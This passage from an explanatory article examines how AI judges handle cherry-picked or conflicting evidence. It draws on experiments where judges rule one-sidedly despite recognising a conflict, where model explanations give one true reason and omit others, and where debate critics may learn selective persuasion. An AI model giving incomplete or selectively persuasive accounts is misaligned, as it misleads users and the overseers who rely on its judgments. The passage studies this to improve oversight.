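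A judge also needs a verdict option that fits the case. When the panel of older models could only answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient, it chose "supported" or "refuted" for 88.7% of the conflicting claims. When it also had a "conflicting" option and instructions for using it, that share fell to 18.7%. A judge that can only pass or fail the migraine summary similarly has no verdict for a text that is accurate but one-sided.

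The judges took sides at broadly similar rates when the evidence conflicted and when it was insufficient, although AVeriTeC supplied only 35 claims with insufficient evidence. This suggests a general tendency to give a conclusion when they should withhold one. Searching for more evidence might settle a claim that lacks it, but that remedy won't help a judge that already has both sides and reports only one.

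### Recognising the conflict and ruling anyway

Xu asked the judges about the same evidence again in a fresh conversation and required them to support any conflict they reported with an exact quotation for each side. GPT-5.6 Terra reported a conflict and quoted both sides in 29 of the 44 cases where it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. On one-sided claims that they had judged correctly, they reported a conflict only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively, so they weren't just agreeing with the question.

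This second query changed no verdicts because it was only about the evidence. It also worked for only two of the four judges. The other two detected a conflict in little more than half of the cases they had themselves labelled conflicting, so Xu drew no conclusion about them.

Listing the evidence first was an attempt to use this recognition. Three of the four judges then took sides less often, and the small rise for Mistral could be chance. But the improvement came partly from a greater tendency to call any claim conflicting. GPT-5.6 Terra took a side on 17 fewer conflicting claims but wrongly called 11 more one-sided claims conflicting. The result was much better for gpt-oss-120b, which took a side on 14 fewer conflicting claims and wrongly called no more one-sided claims conflicting than before.

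The lists also show that naming contrary evidence isn't enough to stop a judge from taking a side. In 67% of the cases where GPT-5.6 Terra still took a side, its list included evidence against that side. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure was 70%. These lists typically included two such items.

Some of these verdicts may be reasonable, however. A person who read the evidence on face masks might well call the claim false and treat the point about lung disease as a minor exception. When two reviewers labelled 20 claims under the same written instructions, one thought three should keep the "conflicting" verdict, and the other thought two different ones should. The planned larger review never took place. The percentages therefore measure disagreement with AVeriTeC's labels, and nobody has confirmed how many of those disagreements were mistakes.

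A small model may not mention a conflict between documents even when the prompt asks it to. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave Qwen 0.8B questions with two documents that supported incompatible answers, and told it to describe any disagreement before answering. It acknowledged the disagreement in 35.3% of 1,500 responses. In one case, the documents dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and 1989, and the model answered 1989 without mentioning the disagreement.

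Assefa and Cho could predict almost perfectly from the model's activations which document it would answer from, and could change its choice by altering those activations. A separate signal, strongest before the response began, partly predicted whether the model would mention the conflict. They also altered activations to encourage disclosure in 109 cases where the model had ignored the instruction. At best, it acknowledged the conflict in 46 of them. Mentioning a conflict and choosing between the sources thus seem to be partly separate processes, at least in a model this small.

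### The verdict repeats the reasoning

Xu's judges had to write one to three sentences of reasoning before their verdict. Xu checked whether gpt-oss-120b was still likely to give a different verdict after that reasoning, by recording the probability of each word it might have written at that point. In all 279 responses, the verdict it gave had a probability of at least 99.998%. In the 57 cases where it took a side on a conflicting claim, "conflicting" was never among the 20 most likely alternatives.

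The reasoning had already committed the judge to a verdict. If the preceding sentence concludes that the evidence refutes the claim, the judge only has to copy that conclusion into the verdict field. This is an extreme form of the narrowing that Wang, Zhang and Choi found when GPT-4o explained its choice before giving it. A user therefore can't tell from the probability of the final word whether the judge came close to another verdict.

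The finding doesn't show when the judge decided, or that the reasoning caused the decision. The judge may have decided while reading the evidence, or only while writing. Xu tested just one model this way, and that model gave different verdicts on 22% of claims when a different company hosted it.

Stated confidence was little better as a warning, since the older panel's average was 90% when it wrongly took a side and 93% when it correctly did so. Disagreement within the panel was more informative. In 13 of the 27 errors with a complete set of votes, two judges had outvoted a third that declined to take a side. Letting a single "conflicting" vote block a one-sided verdict would have lowered the panel's rate of wrongly taking a side from 18.7% to 10.0%, but it would also have lowered accuracy on one-sided claims from 78% to 67%.

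Every rate in Xu's experiment comes from judges that reasoned before giving a verdict. Xu also tried asking for a single letter, which would have put the verdict first, but only to measure probabilities, and the attempt failed. None of the studies described here compares critique-first with verdict-first judging on cherry-picked material, so we don't know whether writing a critique first makes judges more or less likely to present one side of the evidence as the whole.

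### True reasons that lead to the wrong remedy

A critique can cherry-pick by giving one true reason for an unfavorable verdict and leaving out others. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studied this in explanations of why a rule system had refused a request. In one case, a family applying for public housing in the United States had assets above the $100,000 limit and owned a home they could live in. Either fact alone barred them. Gemma-4-12B's explanation cited only their assets. This was true, but if the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

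Whether an explanation can help depends on how the reasons for the decision overlap. Suppose a refusal has several independent grounds, each consisting of one or more facts. Changing only the facts in the explanation can reverse the refusal if and only if they include at least one fact from every ground. In the housing case, the assets are one ground and the home is another, so changing only the assets would not reverse the refusal. If every ground involved the same fact, such as the applicant's role in an organisation, an explanation naming only that fact would be enough.

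Arunkumar built working versions of seven rule systems, covering computer access and eligibility for public benefits, and collected 141,750 explanations from 20 models. In six of the seven systems, for at least 95% of refusals with two or more grounds, changing what any single true ground named would not have been enough for the person to succeed. Among the models' explanations of these refusals that fully stated a true ground, 37% named nothing the person could change that would have been enough to succeed.

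Three judges then rated 2,800 of these explanations each. They saw the case and the explanation, and gave scores from 1 to 5 for whether the reasons were true, whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved, and overall quality. Arunkumar compared the scores with the exact answers from the rule systems. The table gives the AUC for telling useful explanations from misleading ones, where 0.5 is again chance:

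| Judge | Are the reasons true? | Would acting on them work? | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 for truth, as expected, since most misleading explanations were true. The question about acting on the explanation made GPT-6 Luna check what would happen to the application next, which depends on the grounds the explanation left out.

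Asking first about acting on the advice also seems to have improved the judge's quality ratings. GPT-6 Luna's ratings of the same 700 explanations had an AUC of 0.94 when they came right after that question and 0.89 when they were made in a separate call. So a specific question before a general verdict can help, although the effect was modest and Arunkumar reports it for only one judge.

Instructing three small models to tell the person exactly what to change made almost no difference to their explanations. Instructing models to name every rule that caused the refusal helped all 14 open models that had much room to improve, by 14 to 61 percentage points. Listing a text's required facts before checking them has a similar advantage. Even so, when a refusal had four or more grounds, the small models' explanations gave a possible remedy only 43% of the time.

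"Possible" is also a lenient standard, because an explanation meets it if some change to the facts it names would work, even a change it didn't suggest. When Arunkumar applied the exact changes that three small models proposed, advice from explanations that passed this test worked in only 59% to 64% of cases.

Critiques of ordinary texts can fail in the same way. If a judge's only complaint about the migraine summary is that it doesn't say how many patients took the drug, the writer can add the number and still have a one-sided summary. The equivalent of Arunkumar's better question might be whether a patient who read only the summary would make the same choice as one who read the whole report. Unlike "Is this summary accurate?", that question directs the judge to the evidence that would change the choice. It is untested, and it would be harder to answer than a question about fixed rules because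 patients weigh benefits and risks differently.

### Adding an opposing critic

Instead of relying on one judge to look for the other side, a system can assign a second model to argue it. In the treatment example, suppose that an opponent has the same ten results and shows up to three failures. A naive judge now weighs three successes against three failures, which gives odds of 8 to 27, or a 23% chance that the treatment is good. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the ten trials found:

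| Results of the ten trials | Chance of a good treatment, given all ten | Naive judge, advocate only | Naive judge, both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 successes, 7 failures | 0.4% | 89% | 23% |
| 6 successes, 4 failures | 44% | 89% | 23% |
| 8 successes, 2 failures | 97% | 89% | 47% |

The opponent helps the judge a great deal when the advocate has a weak case. But when the full evidence is eight successes and two failures, an advocate who shows three successes misleads the judge only slightly. An opponent who then shows both failures makes the judge much less accurate, because giving each side equal space makes lopsided evidence look balanced.

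A judge that allowed for selection would do better with the opponent's help. If it could rely on the opponent to show any third failure, it could infer from seeing only two that eight trials had succeeded. One sentence from either side giving the totals would provide the same information. An opposing critic that reports how many results are favourable and how many are unfavourable is therefore more useful than one that answers three favourable examples with three unfavourable ones.

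Evidence can stay hidden even when two advocates argue opposite sides. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) models two advocates, each with their own evidence, and a receiver who averages what they show. Suppose each item has a value from 0 to 100, with higher values favouring the first advocate, and the average is 60. The first advocate won't show an item worth 55 because it would lower the average, and the second can't show it because only the first has it. In the model's equilibrium, the first advocate shows the items above the receiver's final average, and the second shows those below it.

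For the migraine summary, both critics could read the full trial report, so either could bring up the liver injuries. If the injuries were reported only in an unpublished study that the company held, the opponent could do little more than ask how many studies there were.

Training a critic to win arguments may also teach it to select evidence. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of persuasion by language models, gives the selective use of facts as a case where there may be no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation. The review also cites a 2024 experiment in which Khan and colleagues found that language models' judgments of persuasiveness correlated fairly well with people's. Developers could therefore use model judges as a cheap source of feedback for training persuasive critics. If such a judge neglects selection,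 as many of Enke's participants did, it will reward a critic for showing only the three successes out of ten. An opponent could make this tactic less effective by pointing out the omission, but only if the judge checks the objection against the source. A judge that defers to other models' claims, as one often did in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, would miss whatever both critics had left out.
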